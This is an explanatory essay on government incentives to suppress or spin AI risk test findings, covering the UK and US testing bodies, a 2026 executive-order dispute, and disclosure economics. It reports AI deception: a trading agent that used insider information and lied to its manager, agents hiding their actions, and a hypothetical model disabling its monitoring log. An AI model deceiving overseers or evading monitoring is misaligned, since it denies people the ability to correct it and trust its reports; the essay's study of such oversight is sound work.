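# Governments' incentives to suppress or spin findings about AI risk

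## What do government AI testers find, and how can a finding be buried or bent?

Government AI testers are public bodies that evaluate advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour. The governments that run them also fund AI research, buy AI products, seek investment from AI companies and compete with other states to lead the field. A test that exposes a serious fault can therefore embarrass the government that paid for it. People disagree about whether governments hide or distort such results, and much of the disagreement is about what happens to a finding between the test and the press release.

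### The two main testers

The larger of the two main testers is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Rishi Sunak's government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. They study whether a model can help someone carry out a cyber-attack, how well its safeguards hold, whether it behaves as its makers intend, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, in which the developer gives the institute a model before its public release. The institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this voluntary system in August 2026 but declined to rule out legislation, according to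 eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The government's founding paper for the institute, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public as recipients of the results, but says the institute will share "appropriately".

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and, late in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the British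 figure. CAISI also works by voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and a spokesperson said the two older agreements continued on updated terms, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, and developers frequently supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In that announcement, NIST describes developers and other parts of government learning from the tests but does not promise to tell the public.

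### Why misalignment evidence is easy to dispute

Much of this testing measures capability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in software or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Misalignment, by contrast, is when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend, such as deceiving them or acting outside its authorised scope.

In an early British example, Apollo Research, an outside group working with the AI Safety Institute, set up a language model as a trading agent for a fictional company. The test was prepared for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The researchers made the agent aware that insider trading is illegal, then sent it messages from a simulated employee suggesting that the company was close to bankruptcy, and a tip from a "colleague" about an unannounced merger. The agent bought the stock 70% of the time, according to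 the AI Safety Institute (2024). When its manager asked whether it had inside information, it frequently lied, having reasoned in a private notepad that it was better not to admit the trade. The institute cautioned that this single demonstration could not show how likely such behaviour was in real use. Eastern Eye reported in August 2026 that AI systems in later tests had attempted cyber-attacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions, all without being told to.

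The trading result is much harder to verify than a crash-test result. In a crash test, the car hits a standard barrier at a standard speed, sensors in the dummy record the forces, and a sceptic can buy the same car and repeat the test. The 70% figure comes from one set-up and might change if the researchers removed the threat of bankruptcy or reworded the tip. It also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do or tends to do. Prompts, tools, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards all affect what testers see. Outside testers usually get limited access and little time, so a clean result may only mean that they did not look hard enough.

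Interpreting the results is even harder. A critic can argue that the model was role-playing in a scenario that strongly invited a crime. A defender can reply that an agent with a real brokerage account might well receive similar messages. In 2024 the institute acknowledged that the field had virtually no established standards of best practice. It also sensibly keeps its detailed methods confidential to prevent manipulation, so an outsider often cannot settle the argument by repeating the test. A minister who dislikes a misalignment finding can easily cite a respectable scientific reason to doubt it.

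### From the test to the headline

Suppose a new model comes from a national champion, a company whose success its government treats as a national interest, and the model switches off the log of its own activity in one out of five test runs. Whether the public hears about this depends on a series of decisions, and most of the people making them will have ordinary reasons for their choices.

Someone must first choose to test the model. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model, and it selected models by estimated risk, using clues such as the computing power used to train them. CAISI has less money. Limited resources can therefore explain gaps in testing. But a gap is a distortion if officials steer testers away from a model because they fear the results. This is the hardest distortion to detect because it leaves no finding to leak.

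A government can also limit which risks it tests the model for. The American centre's mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs its national-security evaluations to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. Testers who read this narrowly could examine the invented model's hacking skills for weeks and never check its log, although "such as" allows them to test for other risks.

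Britain offers a similar case with a different outcome. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that the word "security" in the institute's new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). His examples did not include loss of control over AI systems, one of the four testing priorities in the institute's founding paper. Yet the institute still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, so the new name did not end that work. The tests a body has run are much better evidence of its scope than its name or mission statement.

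What testers find depends on how much testing they do. If a model switches off its log in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, a team that does five runs has about a one-in-three chance of missing the behaviour, while a team that does twenty has about a one-in-a-hundred chance. A minister who cuts the testers' staff, or a developer who delivers the model a few days before launch, can therefore change the finding without editing the report.

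The next step is drafting, where the same event could be described as "the model disabled its monitoring" or "in an artificial scenario the model sometimes altered a configuration file". A cautious editor can add caveats until little of the finding remains, or ask for one more replication. Delay often begins with that request, which outsiders find hard to criticise because good scientists want replication. Both testers also give feedback to companies, so the developer has the result in the meantime and may fix the fault. Officials can then truthfully say that the report describes a model nobody uses any more.

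At clearance, people outside the test team decide whether the report may come out. In Britain, officials with a stake in the findings now work close to the testers. The government moved UK AISI into the Cabinet Office in July 2026, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the adoption of AI in the public sector. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government has the job of unlocking AI's opportunities for growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Until the end of September 2026, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Testers this close to the Prime Minister can warn him quickly, but they may find it awkward to publish a warning he would rather keep out of print. This is not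 evidence that anyone has interfered with a report.

If clearance fails, the government withholds the finding altogether, and the public may not know it exists. Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that the government gives no running commentary on which models the institute is testing. He said the institute aims to publish results where commercial and security sensitivities allow, but he gave no deadline (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When a report does not appear, outsiders cannot tell whether it is late or secret, or whether the institute tested the model at all.

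Publication carries a risk of selective disclosure, in which a government releases true findings that suit it and withholds those that do not. It might release the invented model's good scores on resisting hackers and leave out the log. UK AISI said in 2024 that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. Those are legitimate reasons to withhold results, but readers who see only the published portion cannot confirm that they were the actual reasons.

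Developers sometimes publish government testers' findings in system cards, documents that describe a new model and its tests. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that the British testers were more skilled. It could equally mean that CAISI's findings stayed inside the government. CAISI's own reports can't show which explanation is right because, according to the same article, the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June 2026.

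The minister's press line is the last place a finding can be distorted, and it reaches the most people. Spin means presenting a published finding so that readers conclude something the evidence does not support, whether reassuring or alarming. UK AISI does not aim to designate any system as safe, so a minister who announced that government experts had tested a model and found it safe would be spinning. So would a minister who cited the trading demonstration to warn that AI agents break the law seven times out of ten. A government that is hosting a summit on AI's dangers, or seeking money for its institute, has some reason to overstate those dangers. UK AISI later acknowledged that its 2023 summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluations research.

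### Suppression and lawful withholding

Suppression means withholding or delaying a finding because of its political or economic effect, not because its contents are dangerous. The definition depends on motive because governments have good reasons to withhold some results. A report may contain the exact steps testers used to get a model to help with a weapon. It may include trade secrets that the developer shared in confidence, and testers with no legal right of access could expect to lose access if they published them. The work may also be unfinished, and publishing it early could spread a wrong number. An official who wants to bury a finding for political reasons can cite any of these concerns, and the concern may be real.

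Asking whether the government would have published the same finding if it had been politically welcome helps to show whether officials withheld it for security or to avoid embarrassment. Instructions for a weapon are as dangerous in a flattering report as in a damning one, so officials worried about the instructions will withhold both, while officials worried about embarrassment will withhold only the damning one.

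Nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise, but some evidence can help show whether a government suppressed or spun a finding. A publication rule written before officials knew the result is valuable because departures from it are visible. It also helps to compare two findings of similar sensitivity, only one of which pleased the government. Successive drafts can be even more useful because they show what an editor removed. An editor who deletes the method but keeps the failure rate is probably protecting the public, while deleting only the failure rate is harder to explain that way. Timing is weaker evidence. A report that appears unchanged the week after a trade deal looks suspicious, but reports are late for many ordinary reasons.

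### How much weight the evidence can bear

Claims about suppression reach the public through documents, named witnesses and anonymous sources. A contemporary document, such as an instruction, a marked-up draft or an official letter, normally deserves the most weight because it records what someone wrote at the time and others can check it, though the writer may not have been candid. A named witness can explain what the documents leave out and risks their reputation by doing so, but a former official may also have a grievance or an imperfect memory. An anonymous source may reveal more than either, but readers cannot judge the source's position or motive, and two anonymous sources may be repeating the same conversation. Reporters have good reason to protect these sources, because an official who describes interference may lose their job. Anonymity should lower confidence in a claim, but not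 to zero.

An episode from the autumn of 2026 combines all of these kinds of evidence. Politico reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its two anonymous sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. UK AISI then published a letter stating that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, as Anthropic had made clear. On 12 October Narayan said publicly that his government had spent weeks working with Washington and the companies "to retain access", and that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that ministers had never confirmed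 that the institute had lost access more widely.

The letter is good evidence that British testers lacked one model, but it does not explain why. The claim that the White House requested this rests on the two anonymous sources, and the minister's remarks are consistent with their account but do not confirm it. There is even less evidence about motive. The White House could have made such a request to control what foreigners might publish about American models, or out of an ordinary security concern about sending a powerful new model abroad before anyone in Washington had examined it.

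## Why would a government want bad news about AI kept quiet?

The White House had at least two possible motives for keeping new American models from British testers, and a government has several more for keeping a finding from its own public. Each motive affects particular officials, but evidence that an official had a motive does not prove that the official acted on it. Most of the public record documents pressure on officials that falls well short of suppression.

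### Growth, champions, contracts and blame

A government that has promised growth from AI needs investors to fund it and employers to adopt it. News that a leading model deceives its users threatens both, because investors may expect new rules and a hospital manager may put off a purchase. Economic ministries feel this pressure first, along with leaders who campaigned on the economy. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity opens by crediting his administration with "tremendous technological growth and economic investment" in AI (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register). Two weeks earlier, he had told reporters that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" (TAG24, *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order*).

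Wanting growth can also give a government reason to be candid about AI risks. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that large companies may hesitate to use the latest models if they cannot tell whether the models expose them to serious risks. A minister who needs a good investment figure this quarter will probably give that argument less weight than one who expects to be in office in five years.

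When a government backs national champions, its interest in avoiding bad news is concentrated in a few firms. If ministers have relied on one company for data centres and prestige, bad news about its model also reflects badly on their policy. The company also has leverage because it can move an investment elsewhere or stop giving testers voluntary access. The officials who negotiate such deals feel this pressure most, even if the company never makes a threat. The public evidence mainly shows close ties between governments and AI companies. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, pitched Trump's AI accord with technology companies at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. That is unusual influence for a company to have over its own oversight, but drafting an accord is very different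 from editing a test report.

A company can also lose a government's favour, and officials in a dispute with a company may have reason to publicise its faults. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over a contract when it announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, has said the President is not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

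Governments also buy AI. When testers find a serious fault in a model that an agency has built into its work, the agency must stop using the model or explain why it hasn't. Publishing the fault may also show an enemy how to attack the agency. Procurement officers and commanders therefore have both career and security reasons to keep quiet, and outsiders will struggle to tell which motivated them. Government demand for AI is growing. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump pressed these agencies to move faster on AI and form deeper partnerships with AI companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. The officials who handled the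 problem and the companies that caused it therefore shared an interest in keeping the contracts. This does not show that anyone hid a finding, since some safety measures have to be secret to work.

Fear of blame works differently, because it can discourage officials from testing at all. A test report on file proves that the minister knew about the risk. If he publishes it, he must act or defend doing nothing. If he hides it and an accident follows, a leak could end his career. A nervous official is therefore safest if he never commissions the test, so this motive should lead officials to skip tests more often than they hide reports. Political aides share the motive, as do the managers of a testing body that has already given a model a favourable review.

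In the United States, the fear of blame has a partisan side. Trump repealed President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and some of his officials worried that a new order would look like the regulation they had attacked, according to TAG24. When he signed one anyway, the Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Any alarming finding gives critics like Warner more to criticize. Officials rarely write such a motive down, so the evidence for it will usually be circumstantial.

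### The order that Trump pulled and then signed

The race with China is the best-documented motive, because the President stated it himself. A leader who believes his country must stay ahead will see anything that slows its AI developers as a gain for the rival. An alarming finding can slow them by prompting new rules, a delayed launch or public opposition. The President and his security advisers have this motive themselves, and industry allies can appeal to it against proposals they dislike.

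Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, and the White House wanted an early look at models of that kind. From the end of April 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, consulted the large AI companies, which stated their red lines on the wording of the planned executive order. An anonymous source told Politico that the office asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to TechCentral.ie's summary, *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026).

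The draft order was mild and ruled out any mandatory licence. Developers could volunteer a model for government testing up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency would lead a classified process to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify, and the Treasury would run a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the plan, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

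The White House invited company leaders to the signing of an order on Thursday 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He also said he had thought the order "could have been a blocker". Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* connects that remark to AI's role in the economy.

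Trump's reasons are on the record, but the account of who persuaded him comes from anonymous sources, and part of it is disputed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had seen the draft and seemed willing to accept it. He began to object late on Wednesday and telephoned the President on Thursday morning without telling White House staff, a senior White House official told Politico. Three sources told The Washington Post that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds rival models, also contacted Trump before the ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reports that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the Post's account false and wrote that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had spoken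 to Trump only afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Sacks's role is therefore better supported than Musk's or Zuckerberg's, although the sources for his call are still anonymous.

The most quoted line of the affair shows how such evidence comes to seem more certain as people repeat it. A "source familiar" told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive word for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. The Decoder attributed the remark to a government official, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributed it to Sacks himself. Axios had reported only that, according to its source, Sacks "hated" the order.

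Mint relays the Post's account of the objections and the officials' replies. Objectors said that companies would feel obliged to seek clearance whatever the order said, for fear of the consequences of releasing a model without it, and that reviews would delay minor updates. Officials answered that the plan covered only frontier models, the most advanced systems, and not minor updates. Sacks warned that a later administration could turn the system into a weapon, and officials replied that the order would not bind a later administration anyway. Their reply only partly answers his concern, because although a successor could write harsher rules from scratch, a working review system would make that easier.

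Wiles, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived the order within two weeks, according to the anonymous officials and other sources in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that models were growing more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump decided that the industry would accept a 30-day review, approved the text that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

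The changes are easier to establish than the lobbying, because anyone can compare the signed order with the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares them and identifies two notable differences. The government's early access fell from 90 days to 30, and agencies would now consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary instead of approaching its director. The clause against licensing stayed. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks may have succeeded in delaying the order but had lost overall, since Trump signed practically the same document.

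The episode shows that a president delayed a testing programme, and then accepted a much shorter review, after saying that he feared for his country's lead. It does not show suppression, since nobody hid a result, and the order dealt with models' hacking skills rather than misalignment. There was also a reasonable case for a shorter review. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast-moving race and doubt that CAISI could examine every model in the queue. Still, testers will miss more faults in a third of the time. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary of results, so the public may hear little about the faults that testers do find. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White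 House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September.

### Reasons to raise the alarm

Danger is useful to an agency that wants more power or money. After Mythos, the Treasury gained a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, work that usually falls to NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. A technology industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in this. The order gave the NSA's director the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose hacking skills pass the classified threshold. Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

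Critics of the order saw why officials might want such powers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI. Just Security published an argument that the order could allow indefinite control of the market. The 30-day period ends when a developer releases its model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, but there is no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access. The mechanism depends on the companies' cooperation. An official who hopes to run it has a reason to spin test results so that models sound more dangerous. But the danger may also be real. Banks depend on the kind of software that Mythos could attack, so the Treasury had reason to worry whether or not it wanted more power.

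Officials also fear that a hidden danger will become a crisis while they are in office. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it. Bessent then complained in private that the administration was responding too slowly, according to anonymous officials quoted in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). The meeting shows that the two men were not trying to keep the risk entirely secret, but warning people who can protect their own systems is a much narrower step than telling the public.

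Voters can strengthen this fear. Once the public knows about a danger, the fear of blame that kept an official quiet can push him to speak. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the President to require tests of powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters supported government testing and 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so its numbers deserve some caution. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an administration that knew it had to show some action but had little desire to regulate a booming industry, with midterm elections approaching.

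The race with China also gives the American government a reason to disclose findings, especially about misalignment, more than about most other risks. Suppose American testers find that a common training method produces models that behave well when watched and break rules when they think nobody is watching. If Chinese developers use the same method, the finding is evidence about their models too. If the American government slowed its own companies without sharing the finding, the United States would lose ground to China. If it told Beijing, and Beijing believed it, both countries might slow down and the gap between them might barely change.

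For a warning to Beijing to work, the two countries' methods must be similar enough to share the fault. Beijing must also believe the warning isn't a trick, which probably means giving it enough detail to repeat the test without revealing how to build a more capable model. Beijing might use the warning to fix its models and continue at full speed, although an American official who mainly feared an uncontrolled AI system could count that as a success. There is little sign yet that anyone in Washington has acted on this reasoning. One person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the signing freed Bessent to explore talks with China about a similar framework for advanced AI. Such talks could lead to shared findings, but they could also go on for years without producing any.

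### Why infighting is likelier than a single cover-up

These motives belong to different offices, which disagree with each other. Two senior White House officials described three camps to Politico after the failed signing. Sacks wanted light-touch regulation to help the industry compete with China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael, also citing China, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared China would get hold of them. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position with the voluntary plan. Hegseth's position complicates the idea that a customer protects its suppliers, since the Pentagon buys AI and was pressing for stricter rules.

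Even officials in the same office disagree. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the government would license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and Wiles rebuked him on social media. Yet people told Semafor that officials at Hassett's own council were among those receptive to the lobbying against the order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that one of the council's staff, Ryan Baasch, is said to be advancing Sacks's agenda inside the White House.

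The Commerce Department wanted CAISI, not the intelligence agencies, to remain the main tester of AI models. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies needed to examine models with Mythos's skills, and CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to the classified information that would help. Commerce officials answered that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. Both arguments are reasonable, but each also protects the budget of the officials making it.

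A single cover-up would need all these people to stay quiet, including those who would gain from speaking. The history of the order suggests that they would not. Cairncross's office had companies sign non-disclosure agreements and kept the text out of the usual review by other agencies, but the draft still leaked. Reporters published accounts of the President's telephone calls within a day. Such infighting should produce leaks, contradictory statements and long delays more often than uniform silence.

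A test result may be easier to keep quiet than a draft order, because perhaps only a dozen people know it, and leaking it is a crime if it is classified. Offices can also lose their independence. CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some critics fear that this will mute the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring the centre attention and money.

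Infighting distorts what the public learns even when it prevents a cover-up, because each faction leaks what helps its own case. A finding about hacking has powerful backers in the Treasury and the NSA. It is harder to name an American agency that would gain funding by announcing that a domestic model lies to its testers. Misalignment findings may stay out of public view because no agency promotes them, even if no official decides to suppress them.

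### What each motive predicts

These motives lead to different expectations about which findings will disappear or appear, who will hear of them, and when.

| Motive | Findings at stake | Audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Hides faults in widely used models that might prompt new rules | Investors, buyers and voters stay uninformed | Around investment announcements and elections |
| National champion | Hides faults in a favoured company's models, but may expose those of a company in dispute with the government | The company hears; the public and foreign customers do not | While officials are negotiating a deal |
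| State as customer | Hides faults in models that agencies already use | Legislators, the public and adversaries stay uninformed | After the purchase |
| Blame | Avoids tests, and hides results that prove officials knew of a danger | Opposition politicians and auditors stay uninformed | Until the danger becomes public, when officials start to warn |
| Race with China | Hides findings that could slow domestic developers | Legislators and voters stay uninformed, as well as Beijing | Before major launches, or when the lead looks narrow |
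| Powers and budgets | Exaggerates dangers within an agency's own field | Legislators and the head of government hear | Before decisions on money and jurisdiction |
| Fear of disaster | Reveals severe and imminent dangers | Exposed companies hear first, the public perhaps later | Soon after testers confirm the danger |
| Warning a rival | Reveals misalignment that both countries' models probably share | The rival government hears, perhaps in private | When the rival is close behind |

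Many of these predictions overlap, so a missing report on a popular American model a month before an election would fit half the explanations in the table. Less typical cases are more informative. If an agency hid a serious fault in a foreign model it had bought, its interest as a customer and its fear of blame would explain the decision much better than economic growth or the race with China. If a government stopped publishing findings on all models at once, both foreign and domestic, whether the findings were flattering or damning, a staff shortage or a blanket secrecy rule would become a much better explanation than the wish to protect any one company.

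## What can the public infer from a government's silence?

A government with a bad test result can publish it, lie about it or say nothing. A lie is risky because a single leaked document can expose it, so a careful official will usually prefer silence. Whether silence works depends on what the public concludes from it. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly with salesmen and company managers as examples.

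### Why hiding a known result should fail

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can report or conceal any of several facts about his product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. The buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. Grossman (1981) made essentially the same argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

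Suppose testers give a model a whole-number safety score from 1 (dangerous) to 10 (safe), every score is equally likely, and everyone knows that a score exists. If ministers never published scores, the public would assume the average, 5.5, so a minister with a 6 or better would gain by publishing. Once those ministers publish, silence means a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so ministers with a 4 or a 5 publish too. Silence then means a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a minister with a 3 gains by publishing, and after that so does a minister with a 2. Only a minister with a 1 stays silent, and the public can infer the score from the silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

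The public can infer bad news from a government's silence only under several conditions, which AI testing often fails to meet. The public must be able to check what the government publishes, which is often impossible with misalignment tests. Publishing must also have no downside, but a minister with mildly good news may withhold it to avoid exposing a developer's trade secrets.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman shows his best ones, and a wary buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. If a minister releases three scores out of twenty, a reader should therefore assume that none of the other seventeen is better than the lowest of the three, rather than take the three as typical, as a trusting reader will.

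### Hiding the test instead of the result

Milgrom left open what happens when the buyer can't tell whether the salesman has anything to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up a similar problem to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but would not help a competitor. If investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, they can't treat his silence as proof of a bad one, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and look the same as one with no news.

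A government can do the same with AI tests. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 models are seriously misaligned, that the test is accurate, and that the government publishes only good results. Let *q* be the chance that testers examined any given model. If *q* is 0.6, they examine 42 of the 70 good models, and the government announces 42 clean results. It says nothing about the other 58 models, of which 30 are bad and 28 are good models that nobody tested. A silent case is therefore bad with probability 30/58, or about 0.52. The general formula is:

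P(bad | silence) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − *q*))

| Chance that a test took place | Chance that the model is bad, after silence |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

Silence barely raises the public's estimate that a model is bad above its starting value of 0.30 if people think a test was unlikely. But if they are sure a test took place, unravelling returns and they treat silence as an admission that the result was bad. A suppressor therefore gains more from hiding whether a test took place than from hiding only its result. If voters would demand an inquiry once they thought a model more likely bad than good, the government can avoid one by staying silent as long as they put the chance of a test below about 57%.

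Britain does not say which models its institute is testing, and this keeps *q* uncertain, whatever the reason for it. NIST's statement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations raised *q* for American models in general but did not settle it for any particular model. A developer can settle it by mentioning a government test in its own system card. Uncertainty also harms honest officials. With *q* at 0.6, a ministry that never tested a model faces the same 0.52 suspicion as one that suppressed a bad result, and it will struggle to prove that no test took place.

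Assuming an accurate test is optimistic. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats dangerous-capability testing as an estimate of the lower bound on what a system can do, and tests for misalignment can also miss faults. If every bad model is like the one that switches off its log, a five-run test will pass about a third of them, and the government will publish those clean results in good faith. The chance that a model is bad after a clean report is then about 12% rather than zero.

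Silence is also harder to interpret when good results stay secret for innocent reasons. If *q* is 0.95 but commercial confidentiality keeps half of the good results out of print, the probability after silence falls from 0.90 to 0.45. If a government publishes nothing about any model, whatever the result, the probability stays at 0.30. This is why the public can infer little about any particular model from CAISI's silence since June 2026, and why classified testing can hide suppression as well as protect legitimate secrets. The public can still ask why officials adopted a blanket rule when they did, though that question concerns the rule rather than any particular model.

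### Audiences that do not notice

These calculations assume that the public notices a missing report and draws the right conclusion from it. Most people don't follow model releases and don't know that a report was due. Suppose *q* is 0.95 but only one person in ten notices the silence. That person puts the chance of a bad model at 0.90 while the other nine stay at 0.30, so the average is 0.36. If the government had published the bad result, the evening news would have covered it. Hiding a result therefore works well when few people notice the silence, even if the test itself is no secret.

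The few people who notice a government's silence may have disproportionate influence. They include investors, rival governments and opposition politicians, who have money or power at stake, and journalists, who can tell everyone else. A reporter who compares a list of released models with a list of published evaluations can show thousands of readers which models have no published evaluation.

Attentive people can also be too suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites a study by Luca and Smith, which found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and a study by Bederson and colleagues, in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. Simple unravelling predicts the opposite, since the best schools and restaurants have the most to gain from publishing. Perhaps they felt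 no need to boast. The comparison with AI testing is loose, because students can look up a school's ranking elsewhere, whereas a government may hold the only copy of a test result. Still, the findings suggest that people should not treat every silence as an admission.

Governments also have audiences that want different things. A report that a domestic model is very good at hacking might please generals, alarm banks and attract investors. An official who can't predict the overall reaction may keep quiet about a result that is neither good nor bad for the government.

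### A test designed to reassure

An official who must publish every result can still influence the outcome by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and must report honestly whatever his investigation finds. The judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the evidence brings her to at least 50%. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in every seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

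A government that wants to reassure people can use the same method in the other direction. Suppose 40 of every 100 models are bad, and the public will accept a model only if the chance that it is bad is 20% or less. Without a test, the public rejects them all. A perfect test passes only the 60 good models. If the government instead chooses a weaker test that passes every good model and 37.5% of the bad ones, 75 models pass, of which 15 are bad. That is 20%, so the public still accepts the models that pass. The weaker test raises the pass rate from 60% to 75% without anyone making a false statement.

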